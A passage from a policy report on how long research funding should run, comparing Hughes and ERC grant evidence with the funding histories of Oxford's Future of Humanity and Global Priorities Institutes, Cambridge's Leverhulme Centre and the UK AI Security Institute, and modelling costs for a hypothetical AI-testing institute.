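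Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the first Hughes review was lenient. Among 71 investigators, about 15 percent left the program at the first review and 28 percent of the rest left at the second, so about four in ten had gone after two reviews. The number of papers an investigator had published, or of highly cited papers, made no difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second. NSF's Materials centers, which win about four renewals in five, would lose nearly as large a share over two reviews. The Hughes institute was therefore no easier to satisfy in the long run, but it waited longer before judging results and gave investigators it did not renew two years to find other funding.

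Azoulay and colleagues studied the program's effect on the 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and who did not withdraw voluntarily. They had no list of runners-up, so they compared these scientists with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. Those prizes were small, and their winners still needed NIH grants.

The Hughes investigators were already ahead before their appointment, with an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1 percent in the life sciences, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment, $p$, from factors such as highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age and type of laboratory. They weighted the prize winners in proportion to $p/(1-p)$, so a prize winner with an even chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10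 percent chance. They dropped four investigators who were too outstanding to match and 45 prize winners who had hardly any chance of appointment. Finally, they compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments.

By this measure, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39 percent, the number in the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. NSF required its Science and Technology Centers to submit their first renewal proposals in year 3, when a group taking this kind of risk would probably have had nothing extra to show.

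Manso's theory also predicts more failures. Azoulay and colleagues called a paper a "flop" if its citation rank among papers from the same year was lower than that of any paper its author had published before appointment. They report that Hughes investigators published 35 percent more flops than the prize winners. But on comparable estimates the investigators also published about 26 percent more papers overall, so the share of their papers that flopped was less than a tenth higher. The subjects of their papers are better evidence of exploration. The keywords on investigators' papers overlapped with those on their earlier papers about 10 percent less than the prize winners' did.

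Weighting removes only the differences that Azoulay and colleagues could measure. The eminent scientists on the institute's panels may be good at spotting people about to try something new, and some of those people would have tried it without the award. Self-selection is less of a concern, because adventurous scientists must be nominated and cannot simply apply.

Even if the appointments did cause the change, they gave investigators more money, more freedom to change direction, detailed advice from review panels and prestige, as well as a five-year term. Per dollar, the investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The study is good evidence that this package helped exceptional scientists do exceptional work, but it doesn't show how much a five-year term would do alone.

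### What European Research Council grants pay for

The European Research Council ranks its finalists and funds down the list until the money runs out, which gives economists a comparison group of applicants who ranked just below the winners. Its panels judge proposals only on excellence, mainly how ambitious and groundbreaking the project is, but also whether the researcher can carry it out.

| Grant | Maximum per year over the full term | Minimum share of the leader's working time | Awards expected |
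|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | €0.3 million | 50% | 373 |
| Consolidator | €0.4 million | 40% | 296 |
| Advanced | €0.5 million | 30% | 311 |
| Plus | €1 million | 30% | 30 |
| Synergy, shared by two to four leaders | €1.7 million | 30% each | 48 |

Researchers can ask for more money for all of these except the Plus Grant. Those moving to Europe to take up a Starting, Consolidator or Advanced Grant can ask for up to €2 million more. Starting Grants are for people within ten years of their doctorate, and Consolidator Grants are for those five to fifteen years past it.

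Between 2015 and 2022, the European Research Council asked 25 panels of scientists to judge about 40 percent of the completed projects from its 2007–2013 calls, chosen at random and assessed two years after they ended. According to the council's *The ERC pioneering years* (2024), the panels rated 20 percent of projects as breakthroughs, 58 percent as major advances, 20 percent as incremental and 2 percent as making no appreciable contribution. They considered about 65 percent of all the projects, and 83 percent of the breakthroughs, to have been high-risk with a high potential gain.

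These are good results, but the panels had no comparison group, and they judged how risky each project had been after learning how it turned out. A project that ended in a surprising discovery may look riskier in hindsight. The panels most often attributed weak projects to general underperformance, followed by too much ambition. Their examples of overambitious projects included some with too little time and some with too many goals.

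The European Research Council tripled its grants between 2007 and 2013, from about 300 a year to 900, while the share that led to breakthroughs stayed roughly the same. The council infers that a larger budget would produce proportionally more breakthroughs. That would be true only if the applicants it rejected could not do the work without its money.

### Winners and near-winners

Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, followed the publications of 6,777 finalists from the same early Starting and Advanced Grant calls for up to nine years after they applied. Finalists ranked just above the funding cut-off did not publish more papers, get more papers into top journals or receive more citations than those just below it. The only exception was Starting Grants in physics.

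The winners later received more EU grants, but winners and losers thanked about the same total number of funders in their papers. Ghirelli and colleagues think the losers found money elsewhere, but they couldn't see how much or how long those other grants ran.

Ghirelli and colleagues found no general advantage for grant winners at the cut-off. The result is more convincing because they excluded unsuccessful applicants who won a grant in a later year, which should have made the remaining ones look worse and the grants look better. They could still have missed a modest advantage, because each comparison used only a few hundred people on either side of the cut-off.

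A second method compared how the records of all the winners and the better half of the unsuccessful applicants had changed. This time the winners did gain, mostly after seven years or more, in fields such as chemistry, medicine and the earth sciences. The top-ranked winners seem to account for most of the gain. That fits the Hughes result, which also came from a small number of outstanding people and appeared late. The second method gives weaker evidence than the comparison at the cut-off, because the best-ranked applicants might have improved faster even without a grant.

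A grant matters more when rejected applicants have no other source of funding. Ghirelli and colleagues cite a study from Chile, where a single national fund paid for nearly all research, that found winning a grant added about two papers. Grants to scientists in the former Soviet Union raised output and kept people in science. In western Europe, a rejected finalist could usually find another funder, and the gains from a five-year European Research Council grant over that other funding were too small to detect at the cut-off for winning.

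Papers and citations may be poor measures of a change in researchers' ambition, and Ghirelli and colleagues found no credible way to measure it in their data. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) tried to do so, using the novelty of applicants' publications as a stand-in for risk. It found that applicants with a record of novel work were less likely to win a grant, especially early in their careers, even if they had also written very highly cited papers. Veugelers sat on the European Research Council's governing body, the Scientific Council, from 2013 to 2018.

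According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022), Advanced Grants did not make their holders significantly more adventurous. Starting Grants did, but only compared with applicants who lost in the final round. The study acknowledges that novelty is one kind of risk among several, but these results only weakly support the idea that a long and generous grant changes what people attempt. If the panels prefer applicants with safe records, the freedom of a five-year term goes mostly to people who are less inclined to use it. The Hughes institute, by contrast, tells its investigators to take risks, and they say its first review mainly checks that they have started uncertain new work.

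### Seven-year grants

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced funding for longer grants in May 2025, according to ICOHTEC's *ERC Plus Grant*. A Plus Grant pays up to €7 million over four to seven years, as a single lump sum. Applicants have to explain, in two pages at most, what they would achieve that a regular grant would not allow. The first call, in 2026, drew 198 proposals for about 30 awards, according to EU-Büro's *ERC Plus Grants*. That is a success rate of about 15 percent, the same as for all applicants in the council's early years.

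It will be difficult to learn from these grants whether a longer horizon helps. A researcher may ask for the full €7 million for a four-year project, and even a seven-year project gets twice as much per year as an Advanced Grant normally allows. The panels also give more weight to past achievements than they do for regular grants, so they will choose people likely to do well anyway.

The longer grants also mean the council can fund fewer researchers. The €210 million for 30 Plus Grants would pay for about 82 Advanced Grants of the average size planned for 2027. The council expects to give each researcher only one Plus Grant in a career, so when it ends, someone who has built a team on €1 million a year will have to compete for grants worth half as much a year or find another funder.

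### When the grant ends

A researcher who wants to avoid a gap has to start early. Assuming the council keeps its present rules and calendar, someone whose grant ends in July 2029 could apply for an Advanced Grant in August 2027, near the earliest date the rules allow. If the application succeeded, the researcher would sign the new agreement by October 2028, nine months before the old grant ends. If it failed, the consequences would depend on the stage at which the panel rejected it.

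| Outcome of the first application | Next chance to apply | Earliest new agreement if that succeeds | Gap after July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected in the final round | August 2028 | About October 2029 | 3 months |
| Rejected in the first round with a B | August 2029 | About October 2030 | 15 months |
| Rejected in the first round with a C | August 2030 | About October 2031 | 27 months |

About 70 percent of proposals were rejected in the first round in the early years, so the longer gaps are more likely. The council had planned to make the waiting periods stricter for 2027 to reduce its panels' workload. ResearchMar's *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication* (2026) reports that, after researchers objected, the council kept the old waiting periods for everything except Synergy Grants.

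The grant's leader normally has a university job, so a gap leaves them with a smaller laboratory. The people the grant employs depend on what the university or another funder can offer. A postdoc who joins halfway through a five-year grant can count on it for at most two and a half years. The council's only follow-on money is the Proof of Concept grant, which provides €150,000 for up to 18 months to explore uses of the results and is too small to keep a team together. Neither the council's review nor Ghirelli and colleagues followed the teams, but the funding-gap studies of American laboratories suggest that students and postdocs would bear most of the loss.

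Some teams do last. Valeria Nicolosi, a materials scientist at Trinity College Dublin, hired five people with a 2011 Starting Grant, and her group grew to more than 30 within a few years. Caroline Dean of the John Innes Centre in Britain won Advanced Grants in the 2008 and 2013 calls and used them to study, with Martin Howard, how plants sense the length of winter. Dean said neither group could have done this alone. The council selected both examples as successes, and it has not published how often a first grant leads to a second. In both cases, a university or institute could house the group between grants.

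### What carries over to centers

When an award ends, Hughes investigators and European Research Council grantees mostly keep their jobs and their universities keep the laboratories, so the funder can be patient and then strict without doing much damage. A Hughes investigator could survive a harsh review by going back to NIH, but the same review might destroy most of the accumulated capacity of a center whose staff all depend on one funder.

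Centers may also need less patience from their funders. A scientist with one grant and one project can be left with nothing to show if the project fails, whereas a center with ten projects can let two or three fail and still have results for its reviewers. Researchers at the Materials centers gave similar reasons for liking them. But a center benefits in this way only if its director funds projects that will probably fail, and a director facing a review in year 3 has reason to avoid them.

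Delaying the third-year review of Engineering Research Centers would add little direct cost. Five of the first 50 centers failed that review. If NSF had waited until year 5 and closed the same five then, it would have paid for ten extra center-years, about 2 percent of the cost of running 50 centers for a full term. The total cost would be higher if some centers worked less hard without an early review, or if weaker groups applied because they knew they would have five safe years.

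The Hughes program supports long terms in which the funder judges results late and winds down support slowly. It doesn't support permanent funding, since many investigators lost their appointments by the second review. It also doesn't show whether there should be a date after which funding can't be renewed, because Azoulay and colleagues compared Hughes investigators with scientists on NIH grants, and both groups could keep renewing their funding.

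## How safety research institutions have fared under their funding terms

Groups that study the risks of AI can lose the same kinds of capacity as Canada's networks or NSF's centers, but some of it is harder to hand over. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities learn much of the work by doing it. When a model fails a test, an experienced evaluator can often tell whether the model lacks the ability or the tester set the task badly. Evaluators take this skill with them when they leave. But while an engineer who leaves a closed center for industry can carry on with much the same work, an evaluator who joins an AI company may do excellent work there but can no longer give an outside opinion of its models.

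Evaluators also build up test suites, which are collections of tasks with a way of scoring the results. A funder could try to archive these, as DARPA did with speech recordings when it paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium. But the consortium sells its data to anyone, while some safety tests have to stay secret, because a company that trained a model on the questions would get good scores whether or not the model was safe. Tests also become too easy as models improve, so a test suite needs somebody to keep writing harder ones, beyond the code maintenance that the toolkit from DARPA's explainable-AI program needs.

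An outside group can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The developer has to trust the group with commercial secrets, and the public has to trust the group to publish bad results about a company it depends on for access. Some of this trust is in individual people. Much of the rest depends on signed agreements and the organization's past behavior, so a successor would have to earn it again even if it hired the same people. Evaluators also need records of past incidents and failed tests to tell new problems from old ones.

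Four institutions have funding histories clear enough to compare. Oxford hosted the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, and the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on the ethics and economics of doing good. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the nature and effects of AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute is the only one that mainly tests AI models. The university institutes worked mostly on ideas and policy, so their histories are better evidence about the effects of host institutions and funding than about what happens to organizations that test models.

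| Institution | Host | Main funder | Term | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | The Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy | Three years at first, then a series of grants | Closed in April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | Open Philanthropy paid some running costs | A series of grants | Closed in July 2025 |
| Leverhulme Centre | Cambridge, with partner universities | The Leverhulme Trust | Ten years from 2016 | Still running in 2026 |
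| AI Security Institute | A UK government department | The UK government | Yearly sums planned to March 2030 | Budget increased in October 2026 |

### Oxford's two institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin. Martin extended his support until 2012, and the Oxford school named after him then funded a second program until 2014, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report by a longtime researcher there. If Martin had enforced the original term, the institute would have closed in 2008, before it did most of the AI work people now remember it for. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines much smarter than people, began in 2009 as a chapter of another book and came out in 2014. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers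 in 2011 and 2012.

Money was tight for most of that time. According to Sandberg, the institute received a little over £4 million from the Martin School, an insurance company and private donors in its first eleven years. It started with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, then became its most important funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the latter about three times the institute's income over those eleven years.

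The Future of Humanity Institute left a large part of its funding unspent. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had few administrators to handle hiring. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people from other disciplines, although the institute needed computer scientists and biologists as well as philosophers. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account.

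In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute's host faculty froze its hiring and fundraising. Because the institute employed people for two or three years at a time, the freeze amounted to a slow closure. Any such contract signed before the freeze would have run out by 2023 unless the faculty agreed to extend it. The institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. It lost its lead researchers and most of its junior ones, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of those who remained. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 and blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its final statement.

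A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. That doesn't explain why the university closed the institute when it could have moved it to another department. Sandberg gives far more detail, but he worked for the institute and was sorry to see it go. He does concede that it invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Both sides agree that the university ended the institute, though only Sandberg mentions the money that went unspent.

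The Future of Humanity Institute's experience complicates the finding that Engineering Research Centers lasted because each usually belonged to one university. A single host can keep a group going when the founding funder leaves, and Canada's networks had no host that wanted to do so. But a host also controls hiring, contracts and the bank account, so the institute's host could stop it from using its own money.

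The institute's hiring practices also made it easy to dissolve. It deliberately hired people on short contracts, because a university can rarely dismiss anyone, and offered extensions to only about 30 percent of them. Sandberg thinks this let it take chances on unusual people, which is probably true for a small group of philosophers. The same policy would harm a team of evaluators more, since most recruits would leave soon after learning the job.

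### What left Oxford, and what stayed behind

The largest surviving part of the institute left before the closure. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, set up a program there in 2017 on how governments and companies should manage AI. It grew into the institute's biggest team and in 2021, a year into the freeze, left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Because the team moved together, it could keep its routines and relationships, unlike scientists who left Canada's closed networks individually. Sandberg says the centre has been very successful since then. He attributes the move to the faculty's restrictions, so the freeze may have driven out the team most able to operate independently.

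Others scattered but stayed in touch. Sandberg now works at the Institute for Futures Studies and leads research for Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, a discussion program directed by an Oxford physicist. Toby Ord, who wrote the Future of Humanity Institute's best-known book on the risk of human extinction, is affiliated with the program, and Bostrom spoke there in May 2026. The program is much smaller than the 40-person institute and costs very little. It resembles the annual conference that continued after Canada's protein engineering network ended.

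The institute's records fared worse than its people. The institute lost the ability to update its website in 2022. Ough recalls in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a single page with a four-paragraph statement replaced the site on the day of the closure. Sandberg's reference for the £13.3 million grant leads to a copy of the announcement that an outside web archive had saved nine days before the closure. He had to cite archived copies for much of the institute's history, including its newsletters and early statements of its goals. This is mostly an inconvenience for a philosophy institute, but a web archive could not have saved a safety evaluator's incident records, most of which would never have been public.

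The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018. Its philosophers' work included how to design an AI system that would not resist being shut down. Some time after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants for the institute's operating costs, worth about £2.4 million together. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its website still listed its research agendas, its many publications and the 14 places, from Berkeley to Zurich, where graduates of its training program for young economists had gone.

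The Global Priorities Institute's published history gives no reason for its closure. The institute may have run out of money, or Oxford may no longer have wanted it, and these explanations would support opposite conclusions about funding terms. The closure therefore doesn't support or undermine the case for sunset clauses, but it is useful evidence of what survives when an institute closes.

Research on "digital minds", AI systems that might be conscious or that people might treat as conscious, has continued after both institutes closed. The Future of Humanity Institute started a program on the subject under Robert Long in its last years. In 2024 Long wrote a paper on the welfare of AI systems with a group that included one of the Global Priorities Institute's philosophers. Lucius Caviola, who had studied how the public might react to such systems while on that institute's staff, is now an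 assistant professor at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, according to its parent body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised a two-year post on Caviola's project there (*Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)*, 2026).

A large share of the work on this topic seems to have been salvaged, though someone had to fund it again each time. The topic was also easy to move because it depended on what a few people knew and had published, and needed no laboratory, secret tests or agreement with a company. Research on how to manage AI was probably about as portable. A team that tests unreleased models can't be expected to move its work as easily.

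### Ten years in Cambridge

The Leverhulme Centre is the only one of the four that started with a long, fixed term. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million to fund it for ten years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the proposal, had been the administrator of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had then run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which people from the Oxford institute helped start in 2012.

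Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the grant's long term would help make AI safety a field in which talented people could expect lasting careers. He also said the center would try to raise longer-lasting money on top of the grant. The center had reason to start early, because £1 million a year was a modest sum for a grant meant to help pay for about ten postdocs at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

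The center launched in October 2016, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. If its ten-year grant began then, the funding ended in October 2026. By that time the center had developed some of the features that helped American centers survive. Since November 2023 it has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a third center. It also has a growing set of teaching programs, with a director of admissions and a postgraduate coordinator. Degrees were among the things that lasted best at the Engineering Research Centers.

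The center also planned past its original term. Caviola's postdoc was due to start in May 2026 and stay until 2028, about a year and a half after the Leverhulme money would have run out. The post belongs to one research project, which may have its own funder, so it is weak evidence about the center's core budget. The center's leadership seemed less fully staffed. Its executive director for 2026 was to work three days a week for one year as temporary cover, and the job was open only to existing Cambridge employees, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, which listed fundraising among the duties. The temporary role was meant to free the academic director to help run the parent institute, so it is not necessarily a sign of trouble.

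By then the Oxford branch, which Bostrom had been due to lead, had dropped off the center's list of partners, leaving Imperial and Berkeley. The center also lost its associate director, the philosopher Henry Shevlin, to Google DeepMind. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported that he would work there from May 2026 on machine consciousness and on preparing for human-level AI. A funder that wants outside scrutiny of AI companies should count such a move as at least a partial loss, because the public has one fewer independent expert on the subject. Most ways of counting the salvage share would treat it as a complete success, since he is working on the same subject, probably with more resources.

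A long fixed term seems to have worked reasonably well for this center. It had a decade to find a parent body and build up teaching, and its leaders knew from the first announcement that they would need other money. How well it has really done will depend on what it can still afford in two or three years. American centers that survived usually did so on much less money than before.

### A line in a government budget

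The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its income is one line in the department's plans, with no award or cap. The 2025 Spending Review, which set government departments' budgets, gave it £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. DSIT (2025) then spread this over four years, at £60 million a year until March 2030, and described the money as enough "to maintain current operations".

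The four-year plan was the first multi-year budget for British public research since 2022, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the security it gave. In December 2026 the institute had three years and four months of planned funding left, well above the two-year minimum at NSF's first Science and Technology Centers. But the institute has no overlapping awards, so the time left will shrink every month until ministers publish another plan, which they could do when anywhere from three years to three months of funding remains.

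The funding was also less secure than it looked. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the freedom to move money away from work that was not delivering what it expected. The NSF centers could also lose their money after a bad review, but the institute had no set review date and no panel of outside scientists to carry out the review. The plan started with a 9 percent cut from the institute's 2025/26 budget of £66 million. With inflation at 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 16 percent less than that budget did in 2025/26. In the same plan, DSIT more than doubled the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million.

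Within a year the government had changed its mind about the institute's funding. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor wrote that it kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they built more powerful systems, but that its position was delicate as calls for regulation grew. The next morning the government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that money covers the three financial years left in the plan, the institute's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

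Five weeks later the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read part of the letter aloud at a parliamentary hearing the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", and that nobody knew how far this would go. Being inside the government helped them get a warning to the prime minister more quickly than a university institute could have, but it also lets ministers change the institute's budget, staff and remit.

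So far a change in politics has helped the institute, which got its flat budget under one prime minister and its increase under the next. But neither decision came out of a competition or scientific review, and a later government could reverse the increase just as quickly. Canada's Stem Cell Network got its extra money in much the same way.

In the October package, the government is also putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits that let the lab's scientists use their models for free, though credits at list price cost the companies less than their face value. The credits do not include the right to test unreleased models, and the lab will study biological threats rather than evaluate the companies that supply it. An institution that does evaluate them needs continued access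 to their models as well as funding. The companies can decide how long that access lasts, even if the government guarantees the institution's budget for ten years.

### Four kinds of ending

A safety institution may end because its planned term runs out, its host decides to close it, politics change, or its funder collapses. A funder's sunset clause directly controls only the first of these. The Leverhulme Centre is the one clear example of a planned term, and the term probably helped it, since its leaders could recruit for ten years and had good reason to look for other money early. But the benefit came from the length of the guaranteed funding, and a funder could guarantee ten years without ruling out renewal.

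The Future of Humanity Institute is a harder case for the usual caps. A ten-year cap would have closed it in 2015, soon after *Superintelligence* was published and before the governance program existed. Some of the same people might have started that program elsewhere, but Dafoe found colleagues and a budget at the institute, so closing it then looks like a real loss. A 14-year cap, like Canada's original one, would have closed it in 2019, when it was at its largest.

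Closing the institute after 14 years would have done less harm than it seems. Ord's book on extinction came out in March 2020, so it must have been nearly finished by then. The institute later produced pandemic forecasts with 10,000 users a day and contributed to a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, but its members might have done much of this work at other organizations. They would also have avoided four years in which they could neither hire nor raise money. With a closing date, they could have spent their reserves on moving whole teams, as the governance program did on its own. But the 14-year cap looks good here only because the faculty was about to freeze hiring and fundraising, which no funder could have known when setting the rule.

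The institute mainly lacked a promise from its host, of the kind that Switzerland's centers get as a condition of the grant. Sandberg concluded that a group gains more from lasting money that leaves it free to choose its topics than from a large sum. His institute's experience supports this, since it could not spend the biggest grant it ever received. But he was also glad that the institute had not outlived its purpose, because organizations can lose their mission and keep using resources that newer ones need.

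A fixed end date for funding gives an institution little protection against politics. Ministers who want to close it early can ignore the date, and those who want to keep it can extend the funding, as Canada's government did with its networks. A date may even help an unfriendly government, because the money can run out on schedule without anyone having to announce or defend a closure. This could happen to the AI Security Institute in March 2030 if ministers said nothing about funding for later years. But a date that forced an open vote, like the ones in Colorado's sunset law, would make ministers defend the decision in public.

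An end date does not protect an institute if its funder collapses, because the money stops before that date. Both Oxford institutes faced this risk because they relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. Receiving money in advance reduces the risk but makes an institute more dependent on its host, which holds the money. The Future of Humanity Institute could not use millions of pounds that its funder had already committed because its faculty had frozen hiring.

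## Choosing the terms for a safety research institution

A funder that starts a safety institute controls how long its own money runs, when it decides on renewal and how it treats a group it drops. It can do little about a host that freezes hiring or a minister who changes the budget. Each of the three positions on sunset clauses has a version that avoids its worst known failures.

The best fixed term is ten guaranteed years, which the funder announces at the start. An early review removes weak groups. Funding tapers over the last two years, and the host promises in writing to take over named posts. Switzerland's centers have to make a similar arrangement. The funder allows no exceptions to these terms.

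People who want to keep institutions that work would review the institute's record every few years. They would put it on probation after one bad review, as NSF does with its ecological sites, and close it after two. This approach suits work that benefits from continuity, provided that the reviewers come from outside and sometimes recommend against renewal.

Under open recompetition, the same reviewers assess proposals from incumbents and newcomers. The funder states in advance how much weight reviewers will give to experience, announces the result two years before the current funding ends, and sets aside a budget for several rounds. Without that budget, good incumbents can lose their places because the program has shrunk, as probably happened at NSF's Materials centers in 2026.

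### Forty people and $12 million a year

A hypothetical institute of 40 people costs $12 million a year, or $300,000 per person including offices and computing. Its funder could pay for ten years and then stop. Alternatively, it could make five-year awards and decide on renewal either halfway through year 5 ("late renewal") or at the end of year 3, with a new award replacing the last two years of the old one, as NSF did with its first Science and Technology Centers ("early renewal"). Merit review and open competition can use either renewal calendar.

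The table gives the institute's runway in years at the start of each year, if it passes every review.

| Start of year | Ten years, then a stop | Late renewal | Early renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Lowest point before a decision | No decision | 0.5 | 2 |

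At the start of each of the first five years, staff have a longer runway with the hard stop than with either kind of renewal. With late renewal, their runway is five years shorter in each of those years and the same from year 6 on. The advantage of late renewal is that the institute may still exist in year 11.

Early renewal has a weakness that the table doesn't show. If a review goes badly, the funder pays 80 percent of the budget in the next year and 60 percent in the year after, enough for 32 people and then 24. Eight people would lose their jobs almost at once, so the two-year minimum protects the institute better than it protects its newest recruits. Funding the first of those years in full would cost another $2.4 million.

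The taper costs $16.8 million each time the funder drops a group. If groups fail one review in five, as at the Materials centers, the average cost is about $3.4 million a review, or 9 percent of the $36 million that the institute receives between reviews. The money also pays for some work, because most of the staff are still there during the taper.

Early renewal can also cost less than late renewal. Under late renewal, an institute that fails its first review has already received $60 million, and its 40 staff get six months' notice. Under early renewal, an institute that fails at the end of year 3 receives $36 million plus a taper, $52.8 million in total, and its staff have up to two years to find other work. The saving depends on reviewers judging as well in year 3 as in year 5. They may not, since the Howard Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A first review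 that closes only clearly failing groups would reduce the risk of misjudgment.

The funder also has to pay for a replacement while the old institute winds down. Suppose the new institute grows at the pace of the Danish centers, which had a little over 40 percent of their eventual staff in the first year and about 80 percent in the second. Together the two institutes would cost about $14.8 million in the first year and $17.2 million in the second, in total $8 million more than the usual budget for those two years. A funder without that $8 million would have to shorten the old institute's taper or slow the new one's hiring.

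### The guess that decides whether to close a group

The inequality that separates the three positions also shows whether to replace the institute. A funder should keep the existing group if its yearly output, relative to what a newcomer would eventually produce, is above a threshold of

$$\frac{1-s/T}{1-r}$$

Here $s$ is the newcomer's build-up time, $T$ the period the funder cares about, and $r$ the salvage share. Reasonable starting guesses for a group that tests AI models are $s = 3$ years, $T = 10$ years and $r = 0.3$. These give a threshold of 1, so the funder should keep whichever group would do better work. The next table changes one guess at a time.

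| Guess | Low value | Threshold | High value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up time | 1 year | 1.29 | 4 years | 0.86 |
| Period | 5 years | 0.57 | 20 years | 1.21 |
| Salvage share | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 3.50 |

The salvage share matters far more than the other two. At 0.8, roughly what the studies of American laboratories imply for people, the existing group would have to be three and a half times as productive as its rival to be worth keeping.

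For an evaluator, much of that range comes from a disagreement about values, which better data on where people go would not settle. Suppose the institute closes, and 20 of its people join AI companies, 12 join other outside groups and eight leave the field. A funder who counts safety work inside a company in full would put the salvage share at 0.8. A funder paying for outside scrutiny would count only the 12, for a share of 0.3 and a threshold of 1. Counting company work at half its value gives a share of 0.55 and a threshold of about 1.6.

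A group of philosophers or policy researchers could reasonably expect to salvage a high share of its value after closing, even allowing for the cost of rehiring staff. Fixed terms are therefore easier to defend for that kind of institute than for one that tests unreleased models.

### What should end and what should last

The funder can set different terms for different parts of the institute's work, because some benefit from turnover while others lose most of their value if nobody keeps them going.

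| Part of the institute | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Five years, then open competition | Some subjects mature much sooner than others |
| Director and program leaders | Five years, renewable once | New leaders can drop projects they did not start |
| Test suites | Permanent | Somebody has to write harder tests and keep them secret |
| Incident records | Permanent | Evaluators need old cases to recognize new ones |
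| Secure access to unreleased models | Permanent, with a right of transfer | Developers take a long time to trust an outsider |
| Core technical staff | Open-ended contracts | They know how the tests work and why earlier ones failed |

Research agendas can change without a new institution. The 1996 panel found that some Science and Technology Centers had already moved from their original goals to related research, partly because their fields were moving fast. If agendas lapsed every five years, institutions would have to make such changes.

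The permanent part could be small. If 12 of the 40 people looked after the tests, records and access, they would cost $3.6 million a year, leaving $8.4 million for temporary research teams. A new team could then start with working tests and existing agreements, and might need one year to build up instead of three. With the salvage share still at 0.3, the threshold for keeping the old team rises from 1 to 1.29, so a permanent core strengthens the case for replacing the researchers around it.

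DARPA's worry about long-serving staff applies here, since a permanent team may defend tests it wrote years ago. Every few years, the funder could review whether outside researchers use the tests and whether new models still fail them. If not, another operator could take over the service, the archive and any staff who wanted to stay. A funder can also choose a permanent keeper through open competition, which is how the University of Pennsylvania won the Linguistic Data Consortium.

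Some terms for succession have to go into the contracts at the start, because few companies would want to negotiate a transfer with an institute in its last year. An agreement that lets an institute test a developer's models may end when the institute closes, unless the agreement names a successor or lets the funder propose one. Incident records raise the same problem, because companies may have shared details on condition that nobody else saw them.

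Canada's networks had no such keeper, though the partner organizations that answered Rank's survey seemed to want something like one. Only 7 percent of them thought it inappropriate to pay for preserving a network's legacy after its main funding ended. Few partners replied, and those who did had probably liked their networks, so the survey is weak evidence of what partners in general wanted.

### The price of permanence

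An endowment is the most secure way to fund a permanent institution, and also the most expensive. Spending $12 million a year at a 4 percent draw requires $300 million up front, equal to 25 years of spending, and the investments must earn 4 percent a year after inflation to sustain it.

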